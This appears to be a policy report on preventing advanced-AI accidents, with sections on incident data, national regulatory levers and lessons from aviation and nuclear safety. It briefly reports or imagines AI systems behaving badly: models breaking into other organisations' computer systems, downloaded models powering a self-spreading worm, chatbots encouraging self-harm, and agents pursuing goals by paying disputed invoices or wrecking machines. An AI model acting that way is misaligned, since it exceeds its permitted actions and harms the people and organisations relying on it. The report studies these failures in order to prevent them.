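# Preventing accidents with advanced AI: safety policy for countries with unequal regulatory capacity

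## What an accident with advanced AI is and what preventing one involves

Advanced AI, often called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can do many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing computer code. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections inside the model to improve its outputs. Because developers do not write rules for each task, they cannot tell from the code how the model will behave in a case they have not tried. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier keeps moving.

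An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by independent experts, developers make agents by surrounding a model with software that provides, for example, memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. An agent can therefore pay an invoice by mistake, whereas a chatbot can only give a clerk bad advice about it.

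An advanced AI system usually has a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which puts it to use in a product, an office or a public service. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. Most governments will only ever deal with advanced AI as deployers or as regulators of deployers.

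### Accidents, misuse and the cases in between

An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. In 2026 an Australian patient agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The scribe falsely recorded that she took illegal drugs. The case is number 1695 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms that a nonprofit compiles largely from news reports. Number 1696 is a case of misuse, in which a person intends harm. Police in Vero Beach, Florida, arrested a man whom they accuse of using AI tools to make and distribute sexual images of women without their consent.

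Other cases are hard to classify as accidental or intentional. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced antisemitic text and praise of Hitler in response to users' prompts, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. It is unclear how many of those users were trying to get such answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), xAI described the incident as a failure of content controls, while critics replied that a company that weakens its filters can predict the result. Because of such cases, Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and counts a doubtful case as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

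The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better security may keep criminals away from a system but do nothing for a patient with a false drug history. The distinction also matters when reading statistics, because the official vocabulary does not follow it. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and it includes intentional misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead divides AI risks into misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and slow damage to society, and treats accidents as something that makes all three worse.

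### Five tasks, followed through one payment system

Prevention involves five tasks: finding hazards, putting safeguards in place, having them checked, detecting and reporting failures, and containing failures and learning from them. An invented case shows how they fit together. A ministry of agriculture, in a country with no AI developer of its own, receives about 3,000 invoices a month and is far behind on payments. It hires a contractor to set up an AI agent based on a foreign developer's model. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account and enters the payment in the treasury's system.

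The ministry has to find the hazards before any money moves. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to an accident but has not yet done so. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, sorted AI failures into three kinds that still serve as a checklist:

- In a failure of robustness, unfamiliar inputs throw the system off. A supplier writes 1.250 for one thousand two hundred and fifty, and the agent reads one and a quarter.
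- In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its operator wanted. An agent with orders to clear the backlog by the end of the month may pay the disputed invoices too, since that also clears them.
- In a failure of assurance, people cannot properly watch or control the system while it works. An agent that enters two hundred payments while a clerk reads one invoice is a fair candidate.

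The ministry's team runs last year's invoices through the agent in a copy of the payment system. They find a fault nobody had thought of, which is that when the connection drops just after a payment, the agent reads the invoice again and pays it a second time.

A safeguard is anything that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the harm. The ministry lets the agent enter payments but not change suppliers' bank details. The treasury's system blocks a second payment on the same invoice number, holds large payments until a person signs off, and freezes the agent's payments once the day's total passes a cap. One named official can cut off the agent's access. These limits are set in the treasury's system rather than in the agent's instructions because the agent can misread an instruction but cannot use a permission its account lacks. None of them requires the ministry to understand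 or alter the model.

The ministry wants its backlog cleared and the contractor wants its fee, so neither should judge whether the safeguards work. The national audit office borrows two engineers from a university to test them, and the engineers manage to get an invoice paid twice. The agent sometimes reads the letter O in an invoice number as a zero, so the treasury's system treats the two copies as different invoices. The ministry adds a check that compares supplier, amount and date.

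Four months after launch, the developer updates the model, and the agent starts reading the amount from the wrong line of one common invoice form. It enters sixty overpayments in a morning. At eleven o'clock the total passes the cap, the system freezes the batch before it goes to the bank, and a clerk investigates. So far this is a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but caused no harm. Reporting it to the developer and to every other office that runs the same agent lets them check for the same fault, though everyone involved will be tempted to correct the entries and say nothing.

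The official then cuts off the agent's access, and clerks pay the urgent invoices by hand, which works only if some of them still know how. They check the records and find that eleven overpayments went out on the two previous days, when there were fewer invoices and the total stayed under the cap. Those overpayments were a small accident. The ministry recovers the money and returns to the first task by making a rule that, after a model update, staff must run the old test invoices through the agent again before switching it back on.

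### What two analysts foresaw in 2021

Concern about AI accidents predates today's agents. Arnold and Toner wrote their brief for American policymakers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In one of the brief's invented disasters, software that distributes ambulances across New York starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens at the turn of the year. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the system's odd decisions have always turned out well.

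They also named five conditions that make severe accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complex systems, systems that act too fast for a human to step in, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. The list has held up well, but the brief mostly leaves out general-purpose agents. The systems it describes each do one job, such as spotting skin cancers or running power stations. The closest to an agent is a factory program that takes broad goals from managers. Asked to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, it wrecks the machines that make the chips, so that there is nothing to package. By 2026, real agents had caused incidents.

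Arnold and Toner recommended sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, developing standards and testing capacity, and working across borders. Information sharing has gone worst. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reviews eight years of work on the AI Incident Database, which he founded, and concludes that companies and governments have not formed the hoped-for network to pool their records. Companies fear that a candid account of a harm will reach a plaintiff's lawyer. Governments, he argues, find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than evidence that exposes powerful firms to lawsuits.

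*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found reporting duties specific to AI in the laws of only three jurisdictions as of May 2026. These were the European Union, through its AI Act, California, and New York, where the duties apply from 2027.

More countries now have an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and researches its safety, usually without enforcement powers. But there is still no common standard for these tests. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on the same capability tests, while most entries in its table of safety and responsibility tests are blank. The fourth recommendation has led to the OECD's shared definitions, which leave each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

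### Why the incident counts are not accident rates

The AI Incident Database is the closest match to the repository that the 2021 brief asked for, and its totals are widely cited. Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed below 100. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The large gap between the two counts is a reason to treat both with caution.

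Neither is a count of accidents, because the database also includes deliberate harm. Of the five entries on its front page in September 2026, four concerned people who meant harm, including two police officers who used a licence-plate tracking system to follow women. Entries also differ in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The two matches for 2024 represented two cases, but the twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025, because some entries are composite accounts.

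Even a clean count would lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more harms, reporting more of them, or using twice as much AI. The reports alone don't show which of these explains the increase.

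Driverless cars are a rare case where press-based incident counts can be checked against official records, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the database's press-based record for 2019 to early 2025. The press record held at most four incidents in a month, while the official one held up to 22 collisions, and the two were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The team also sorted each month of both series into phases such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. From December 2020 to November 2024, the press count stayed flat while incidents per million miles trended downwards, though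 the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

The problem is worse for countries outside the English-speaking press. Stanford HAI warns that the database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. A minister who finds no entries for the country can conclude almost nothing about the payment system, because the gap may reflect press coverage. The individual entries are still worth reading as examples of failures that could also happen at home.

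### Three things that "global" can mean

Companies in the United States build the strongest models, and companies in China build the best models that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists language models from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. Few countries build leading systems because developing one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but using one costs very little. An office anywhere can rent a model over the internet, download one, or buy a product that contains a model the supplier never mentions. The many-places condition in the 2021 brief therefore applies across borders, because a developer's update can affect a foreign ministry's payments the same day.

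People who call for scaling AI safety globally can therefore mean quite different things. One is that every country should adopt the same rules. Rules are the easiest part to copy, and shared rules spare developers from having to meet dozens of incompatible demands. But the payment agent's cap worked because someone had built it into the treasury's system, which a statute requiring "appropriate safeguards" would not have done.

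Another aim is to make the same test results usable everywhere, so that a country without a laboratory can use an evaluation done abroad. The World Internet Conference puts comparable and reviewable test evidence first among its proposals for cooperation. This would save much duplicated work, but it has limits. Stanford HAI cites a Slovenian reasoning test on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. A foreign evaluation can show a lot about the model, but it cannot cover the ministry's invoice forms or the permissions on its accounts.

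The most demanding meaning is that every country is equally able to notice a failure, switch the system off, find out what happened and get an answer from the company responsible. Countries differ most on this. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries and judged most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A competent regulator that publishes little would score badly, and 24 countries cannot represent the rest, but the pattern fits the idea that rules spread between countries more easily than the means to apply them.

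Those means depend on a state's staff, money and legal powers, and also on which company it has to deal with. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a handful of identifiable firms ran their fleets under government permits: "When a regulator called, someone answered." A ministry that rents a model from a company with no office, no assets and few customers in the country can't be sure the company will respond.

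## Finding out what a country can control

A government's first step is to list what it can make others do. It can order, inspect, buy on conditions or refuse, and where it can do none of these it can only ask. The agriculture ministry with the payment agent could order its contractor to work within a daily cap, but it could only ask the foreign developer for warning before a model update. A policy that depends on that warning will fail if the developer updates the model without giving it.

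### Four positions and their levers

What a country can control depends mostly on its place in the AI supply chain. It may host a leading developer, host large data centres, be a market that developers don't want to lose, or only use models from abroad. Many countries hold more than one of these positions. The table shows what a country in each position can do if it has passed the necessary laws.

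| Position | Order | Inspect | Buy | Refuse | Only ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a leading developer | Tests, incident reports, a delay | Offices, records, unreleased models | Early access, special versions | A release | Cooperation from developers elsewhere |
| Hosts large data centres | Security measures, customer records, a shutdown | Buildings, chips, power use | Computing time | Land, permits, electricity | An account of what a customer's model does |
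| Important market | Tests and documents as a condition of sale | Documents, and the model if the law grants access | Products on terms that suppliers accept to win a large contract | Sale in the country | Changes to the model in other markets |
| Only uses foreign models | Precautions by public offices and licensed firms | Deployers, their logs and contracts | Products with limits, logs and a way out | Use in offices and licensed sectors | Test results, warning of updates, explanations |

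The jurisdiction where a developer is based is best placed to step in before a model is released. New York's RAISE Act, which Matias and Zhang (2026) assess in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, requires developers of the largest models to have safety protocols, testing procedures, regular audits and a process for reporting incidents. It also sets up an agency to enforce those duties. But the Act determines which models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang object that this cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, where they run and which tools they have. A model that took relatively little money and computing power to train could fall outside the Act even if it had access to a bank account.

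A data centre is hard to move and needs land, electricity and imported chips, so a country that hosts one has strong bargaining power. Few countries are in this position. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. The host country can find out who rents the machines, but it can't easily tell what the renters are computing. Researchers are working on ways to verify how much computation went into a model without exposing the model. Until those methods work, the host's strongest means of control is cutting the power, which would also cut off every hospital and bank that uses the same data centre.

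The European Union is the main example of an important market. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it by trying to make it misbehave. The EU's AI Office can demand information, run its own tests, impose fines and have the model withdrawn from sale.

It is less clear whether such rules help anyone outside the market. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) describe two views in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much, so everyone gets the safer model.

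A country with a smaller market should work out whether it or the supplier would lose more from a ban before threatening one. Forethought, a research organisation, considers secure access to the best models the most important thing for such countries to obtain, and wants them to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. A government that depends so heavily on a supplier is in a weak position to refuse its product.

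A country that only uses foreign models still has power over the people who use them. Schwab and colleagues give examples of measures that don't require a domestic AI developer. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This guidance lacks the force of a statute, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Japan's government makes its suppliers fill in check sheets, and verifies a system before release and again after a major model update. In Chile, an expert told the team, chatbots on commercial sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it.

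All three work because the deployer already answers to the authority for other reasons, so they reach only the organizations and incidents the authority already covers. A bank supervisor can't tell a hospital what to do, and a duty to report fraud or a data breach may not apply to a model failure that involves neither.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these measures work only if somebody can still correct the model or switch it off. The developer of a downloadable, or open-weight, model publishes the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone can copy the file and run it on their own machines. The developer then can't monitor, repair or recall the copies. The host country can demand tests before publication, and a country where products are sold can ban those that contain the model. But neither country can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain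 the model and share the altered version.

Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models on ordinary local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread, and no developer could have stopped it by closing an account. Matias and Zhang conclude that duties to report incidents should apply across the whole supply chain, since the developer of a downloadable model may never hear of them. The World Internet Conference similarly proposes assigning responsibility according to who actually controls the model, its permissions and its use. It also suggests that developers release powerful open models in phases, which gives a government some time to react.

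A downloaded model also has advantages for a ministry. It changes only when the ministry changes it, so the ministry would have had to install the update that made the payment agent read the wrong line. No foreign company can cut off access either. But the ministry has to take over the developer's work of watching for known faults, installing corrections and protecting the server. An office with two engineers may have more control over a downloaded model than over a rented one, but run it less safely.

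### What twenty jurisdictions have on the books

Inventories of AI laws usually show which documents a country has, but much less often who must do what. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the documents provision by provision for the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Peru, Nigeria and Kenya. None hosts a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in a Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general models, but outside estimates put the calculations used below that threshold.

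Five researchers searched statute databases, official gazettes and regulators' websites in June and July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- testing models and checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The team made one record for each relevant section of a document and coded who has to act, at what stage and with what legal force. When a full search of an area found nothing, they recorded an absence. An AI model, Claude, proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The final dataset has 382 provisions from 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences.

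Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have none. The documents list 144 public bodies with some part in governing AI. Nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those nine have no enforcement powers. Nearly four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they were given a role in governing AI.

There are many rules on testing, but most have little force. Of 136 provisions, 90 allow or expect an organisation to assess itself, and six are binding. Schwab and colleagues say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. In their detailed findings, however, they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding duty that reaches the company that built the model, so Korea is probably a second case. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that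 evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Most of the prohibitions (90) ban or restrict a use of AI, while 24 cover an ability of the system and 13 cover a harmful result. An authority can test a system for an ability before release, but it usually has to wait for a forbidden use to happen.

The 22 per cent is a share of sections, so a long law counts for more than a short one. The team built its categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps make the EU's rules look complete. It also coded what the texts require and did not observe what happens in practice. An interviewee in Japan explained that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding provisions may still get companies to comply.

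For a government making its own list, the study's biggest omission is general law, because it covered only rules that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. South Africa has no entry in any of the four areas, but its courts can still hear a claim from a patient harmed by a hospital's chatbot. If a licensing power from 1985 lets an inspector close a clinic, it belongs on the list even though it never mentions computers.

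### What 24 countries can show in public

The means to make and enforce rules are a state's regulatory capacity: its staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 survey of 24 countries, which include the United States and China, comes closer to measuring this. It has six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and testing
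- verification and compliance
- monitoring, warning and response
- accountability, including for agents and open models
- international cooperation and capacity building

These divide into 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has taken part in an emergency exercise with an AI scenario. The researchers gave one of five grades for each indicator and treat the top two as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

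About two-thirds of the countries reach that level for setting standards, and a similar share do for identifying and monitoring risks. The share drops to around 40 per cent for responding to incidents and learning from them, and to about a quarter for incident reporting. Only about a fifth reach it for limiting what a system may do and controlling its deployment. This weakness matters for preventing accidents, because the agriculture ministry's cap and cut-off were controls of this last kind.

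The thirteen high-income countries do clearly better overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries do about as well as the combined group of lower-middle- and low-income countries. Upper-middle-income countries need the most work on accountability and international cooperation, while the poorest group is weak in technical testing and accountability.

The poorest group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Three countries are too few to show a pattern, and India is not representative of the other two, since Schwab and colleagues found nine documents on general-purpose AI there. A small, poor country can therefore learn almost nothing about itself from the group's result.

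A "no" to any of the 130 questions means only that the researchers found no public evidence by 31 August 2026. The questions mostly require a rule or channel to mention AI, so a national cybersecurity hotline that would take a call about a broken AI agent doesn't count. Schwab and colleagues also found reporting to be the weakest area, and half the jurisdictions they studied had no reporting duty of their own. But thirteen countries appear in both surveys, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

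Even a good score may be weak evidence that institutions protect the people they are supposed to protect. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes a household in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, and would do respectably in a national assessment, but the household's domestic worker may not know that a camera is sending pictures of her to somebody's phone, or where she could complain. The paper also cites a comparison of seven AI readiness indexes whose average correlation with one another was only 33 to 47 per cent. A government might therefore set quite different priorities depending on which index it used.

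### Should a country without a developer regulate models?

The dispute is over whether to favour model-level measures, which change or test the model itself, or use-level measures, which govern how people use it in one place. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without a developer should not hurry to pass binding rules for models. The fact that 22 per cent of provisions are binding may lead some readers to conclude that they should.

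Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht's reasons. The EU's AI Act, the leading attempt to regulate the big developers, has faced repeated delays and political trouble over enforcement. International agreements can't bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Rules for foreign technology companies used to work partly because few people were paying attention, which is no longer true of AI. Leicht concludes that these countries should work on how AI is used. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete and even lead in the race to bring advanced AI into government and the economy.

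Leicht objects to regulating other countries' developers, but not to a country developing its own models. In an interview with Tom Reed, he proposes that a group of allied democracies build models together, at a cost of about 500 billion dollars over four years.

Schwab and colleagues reply that the countries in their sample have largely taken his advice already. Most of these countries' laws on AI cover purchasing, public administration, online platforms and banks, and they prefer to see this as a design choice rather than a failure to regulate models. But they don't think rules for use can simply replace rules for development. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and the images can then turn up anywhere the model is available. They also note that a country can close one gap without waiting for a treaty, by attaching consequences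 to its own testing body's findings.

Okolo and Raji speak for the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They start from a different complaint, that a few rich countries and companies write the rules for everyone. Models trained mainly on Western data become the standard that Global Majority countries must use, whatever their own needs. A government that focuses only on how AI is used has to accept that standard. Okolo and Raji want these countries to help shape international agreements from the start, instead of signing texts that others have drafted. They point out that the African Union's 2024 strategy lists two risks of AI that the EU's risk classes don't capture, environmental damage and the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

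This is a good argument for taking part in the discussions, but it is weaker as evidence that a country without its own AI developer can make a foreign company obey its rules. Much of what Okolo and Raji record is strategies and draft laws. They say the Nigerian bill they examined doesn't sort risks by severity and lacks technical specifications, and critics of a 2023 Kenyan bill say it has no effective means of enforcement.

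On accidents, Leicht is mostly right about systems that a country chooses to use. The cap, the permissions and the cut-off in the agriculture ministry were all under local control. His advice covers much less of the harm from systems nobody in the country chose, such as a runaway program running on downloaded models. To prevent that harm, a small state depends on what developers and their host governments did before release, and its best hope of influence is to act with other states.

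Public purchasing offers a middle way, because a buyer can ask for evidence about the model without regulating anyone. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht himself distinguishes such conditions, which apply equally to foreign and domestic models, from conditions that favour domestic suppliers. They say he sees the second kind as a first step towards harmful protectionism. They found no examples of that kind in their sample.

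### The list for two invented countries

Karsia has 60 million people, two large foreign-owned data centres and a market that developers would not want to lose. Lomera has three million people, and its agriculture ministry uses the payment agent. Officials in both countries work through the same six questions.

| Question | Karsia | Lomera |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems could do serious harm here? | 30 of the 210 on its register | 3 of the 14 that turned up in a week of phone calls |
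| Who can switch them off today? | A named official for 22 of the 30 | A named official for the payment agent, nobody for the other two |
| Who already has power over the deployers? | The bank supervisor, the health inspectorate and a market authority that can ban products | The treasury, which approves every government contract, and the central bank, which licenses banks |
| What can the state get from a foreign developer? | Test reports, by law | Nothing by law; logs and warning of updates if a contract provides for them |
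| Who would do the work? | 45 people: 20 in bank supervision, 15 in the market authority and 10 testers in a research institute | 7 people: two engineers and a lawyer in the digital ministry, two contract officers in the treasury and two bank supervisors |
| What happens if the supplier leaves? | A competitor takes over within three months | Clerks pay invoices by hand; the hospital's triage system has no substitute |

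Karsia has strong powers and competent people, but they are in different agencies. The institute's ten testers can't order anything, and nobody at the market authority can read a test report. Karsia should move two or three testers to the authority and let it act on the institute's findings. Karsia also needs to name someone who can switch off the remaining eight systems. The data centres can wait, since controlling the 30 systems doesn't require knowing what foreign customers compute there.

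Lomera should start with a treasury circular rather than an AI act. Drafting an act could occupy Lomera's only lawyer for a year, and the foreign developer might ignore it. The circular can say that the treasury will approve no AI contract unless a named official can cut off the system, the public office owns the logs, and the supplier gives warning of model updates. If the supplier can't promise that warning, the office has to run its old test cases every week. The two engineers should begin with the hospital, where nobody can yet switch off the triage system and there is no plan for working without it.

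## Judging whether a safety practice from another industry fits AI

In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reports her proposal alongside a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems. The proposal is attractive because flying has become so safe, but a practice works in its home industry partly because of conditions there, such as aircraft designs that stay the same for years, and AI may not meet those conditions. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds partial lessons in aviation, finance and medicines, but no complete template. A government therefore has to judge each practice separately, which requires some idea of why accidents happen.

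### Three explanations of accidents

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He explains in *Accidents, Normal* that these systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow. They are also tightly coupled, so one step triggers the next with no slack to stop a failure from spreading. The operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they were trained to, and more than half the core melted. Perrow doubts that more safeguards are the answer, since each adds parts that can interact. He would abandon, shrink or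 redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

This theory seems to apply to an AI agent connected to a mailbox, a purchasing system and a bank account. If it does, the agent will sooner or later have an accident nobody foresaw, and delaying bank payments by a day will help more than adding another monitor. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) expect more such accidents as AI takes on broader roles and operators understand less of the whole system.

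Perrow's normal accident theory has a poor record of predicting which industries are dangerous. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that it puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the riskiest systems. Airliners rarely crash, and no accident has caused a nuclear detonation, while mining, which ranks low, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred how complex an industry was from how many accidents it had. He also classified whole industries, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple a design. A ministry therefore learns little about its own AI agent by classifying AI as "complex and tightly coupled".

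Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with hardly any accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of the 1991 paper that set out this research, lists American air traffic control, the Navy's aircraft carriers and a Californian power grid that included a nuclear plant. These "high-reliability organisations" had deep technical expertise, paid attention to small problems and duplicated important checks. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. If the same holds for AI, a careful deployer can run a hazardous system safely.

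But the researchers chose organisations that were already safe, so the research can't show that these habits made them safe. The staff also understood almost every technical detail of their work, and the technology rarely changed. No deployer of advanced AI is in that position. Leveson and colleagues add that the sailor's authority works because aborting a landing at sea is almost always safe, whereas a pilot who aborts at a busy airport may meet a plane taking off on a crossing runway. Similarly, any clerk can safely stop the agriculture ministry's payment agent, because suppliers can wait a day, but a nurse who switches off a hospital's triage system may not know which patient to see first.

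The two theories may be compatible if we consider how an organization changes over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an account in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts are quicker, and nothing goes wrong until an emergency requires them to coordinate and they no longer can. A ministry faces the same risk if its clerks haven't paid an invoice by hand for two years.

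Engineers offer a third explanation, the systems view, which Leveson sets out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In this view, accidents come from inadequate control over how parts interact, and can happen without any part breaking. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was unsafe even though every part was reliable. When it unfolded its legs during descent, they gave off a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software took the signal for a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

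The systems view predicts that a model can pass all its tests and still cause accidents once an office connects it to other systems. The payment agent made double payments, for example, even though the agent and the treasury's system each worked as designed. This theory is the most useful of the three for a deployer because it focuses on permissions and connections, which the deployer controls. Its weakness is that it requires a description of the whole system and what each part should do. NASA could compare its software with a specification, but nobody has a complete specification of how a general-purpose model behaves.

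### Five questions to ask before borrowing

Each of these questions concerns a condition that some familiar safety practice relies on.

1. Are the ways of failing known? Inspections and checklists look for faults that somebody has already thought of.
2. Can failure rates be measured? If not, nobody can certify that a system fails rarely enough.
3. Does the design stay stable long enough to certify? A certificate covers the version that the inspectors saw.
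4. Is there one responsible operator? A regulator needs someone to license, order or fine.
5. Do operators lose business when a competitor has an accident? If they do, they have a reason to police one another.

| Question | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ways of failing | Mostly, after decades of investigations | Mostly, with surprises such as Three Mile Island | Mostly, for an established process | Partly; rare side effects appear after sale | Partly; new ones keep appearing |
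| Measurable rates | Yes | For small faults; meltdowns only by calculation | For leaks; disasters are too rare | Yes, in trials and in use | Only for narrow, repeated tasks |
| Stable design | For years | For decades | Fairly, though plants modify processes | Yes, the drug stays the same | Rarely, unless a deployer keeps one downloaded version |
| One responsible operator | The airline, with the manufacturer behind it | The plant's operator | The plant's owner, though contractors do risky work | The maker for the drug, doctors for its use | No; developer, deployer and suppliers share control |
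| Shared losses | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

No industry clearly meets every criterion, and one that meets a criterion now may not meet it later. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it added new software to the MAX version. It told regulators that the software's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version of the software differed in important ways. After two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, authorities grounded the entire MAX fleet for more than a year.

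AI does worst on measurement and stability, and each problem makes the other worse. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. Aviation experts agreed on one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and medicines regulators have their own statistical tolerances. AI in emergency response or triage doesn't even have an accident record to start from.

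The payment agent shows how much testing it takes to establish a low error rate. If the agent misreads a share *p* of invoices, the chance that it reads *n* in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A month of 3,000 invoices without an error therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about one in 1,000. To rule out rates above one in a million, the ministry would need three million invoices without an error, or 83 years of work, and would have to restart the count after every model update. Aviation engineers calculate their one-in-a-billion rate from the failure rates of parts instead of counting failures, which they can do only because they know how the parts fail.

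Even if an AI model stayed the same, people would still disagree about what its evaluation should measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that they disagree about this more than about clinical trial endpoints or airworthiness standards.

The evidence on shared losses comes mostly from share prices. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite a study in which one company's drug recall cut the value of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. Electricity companies' shares fell after Three Mile Island, and the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' institute called each plant's owner a "hostage" of the others. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, an accident at one American chemical company did more damage to the others than before. The damage shrank after the industry set up a safety programme, Responsible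 Care, in 1989.

But smaller losses for rivals don't prove that there were fewer accidents. King and Lenox examined the same programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members set their own targets and graded their own progress, no outsider had to verify the results, and the trade association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. The nuclear operators' institute had a stronger threat, since it could pass its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator shut a plant down.

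It is unclear whether AI developers share losses in this way. Customers who lose faith in one chatbot can quickly switch to another, so one developer's accident may help its rivals. A disaster could turn the public against all AI developers, but governments shouldn't count on developers' fear of this to make them police one another.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

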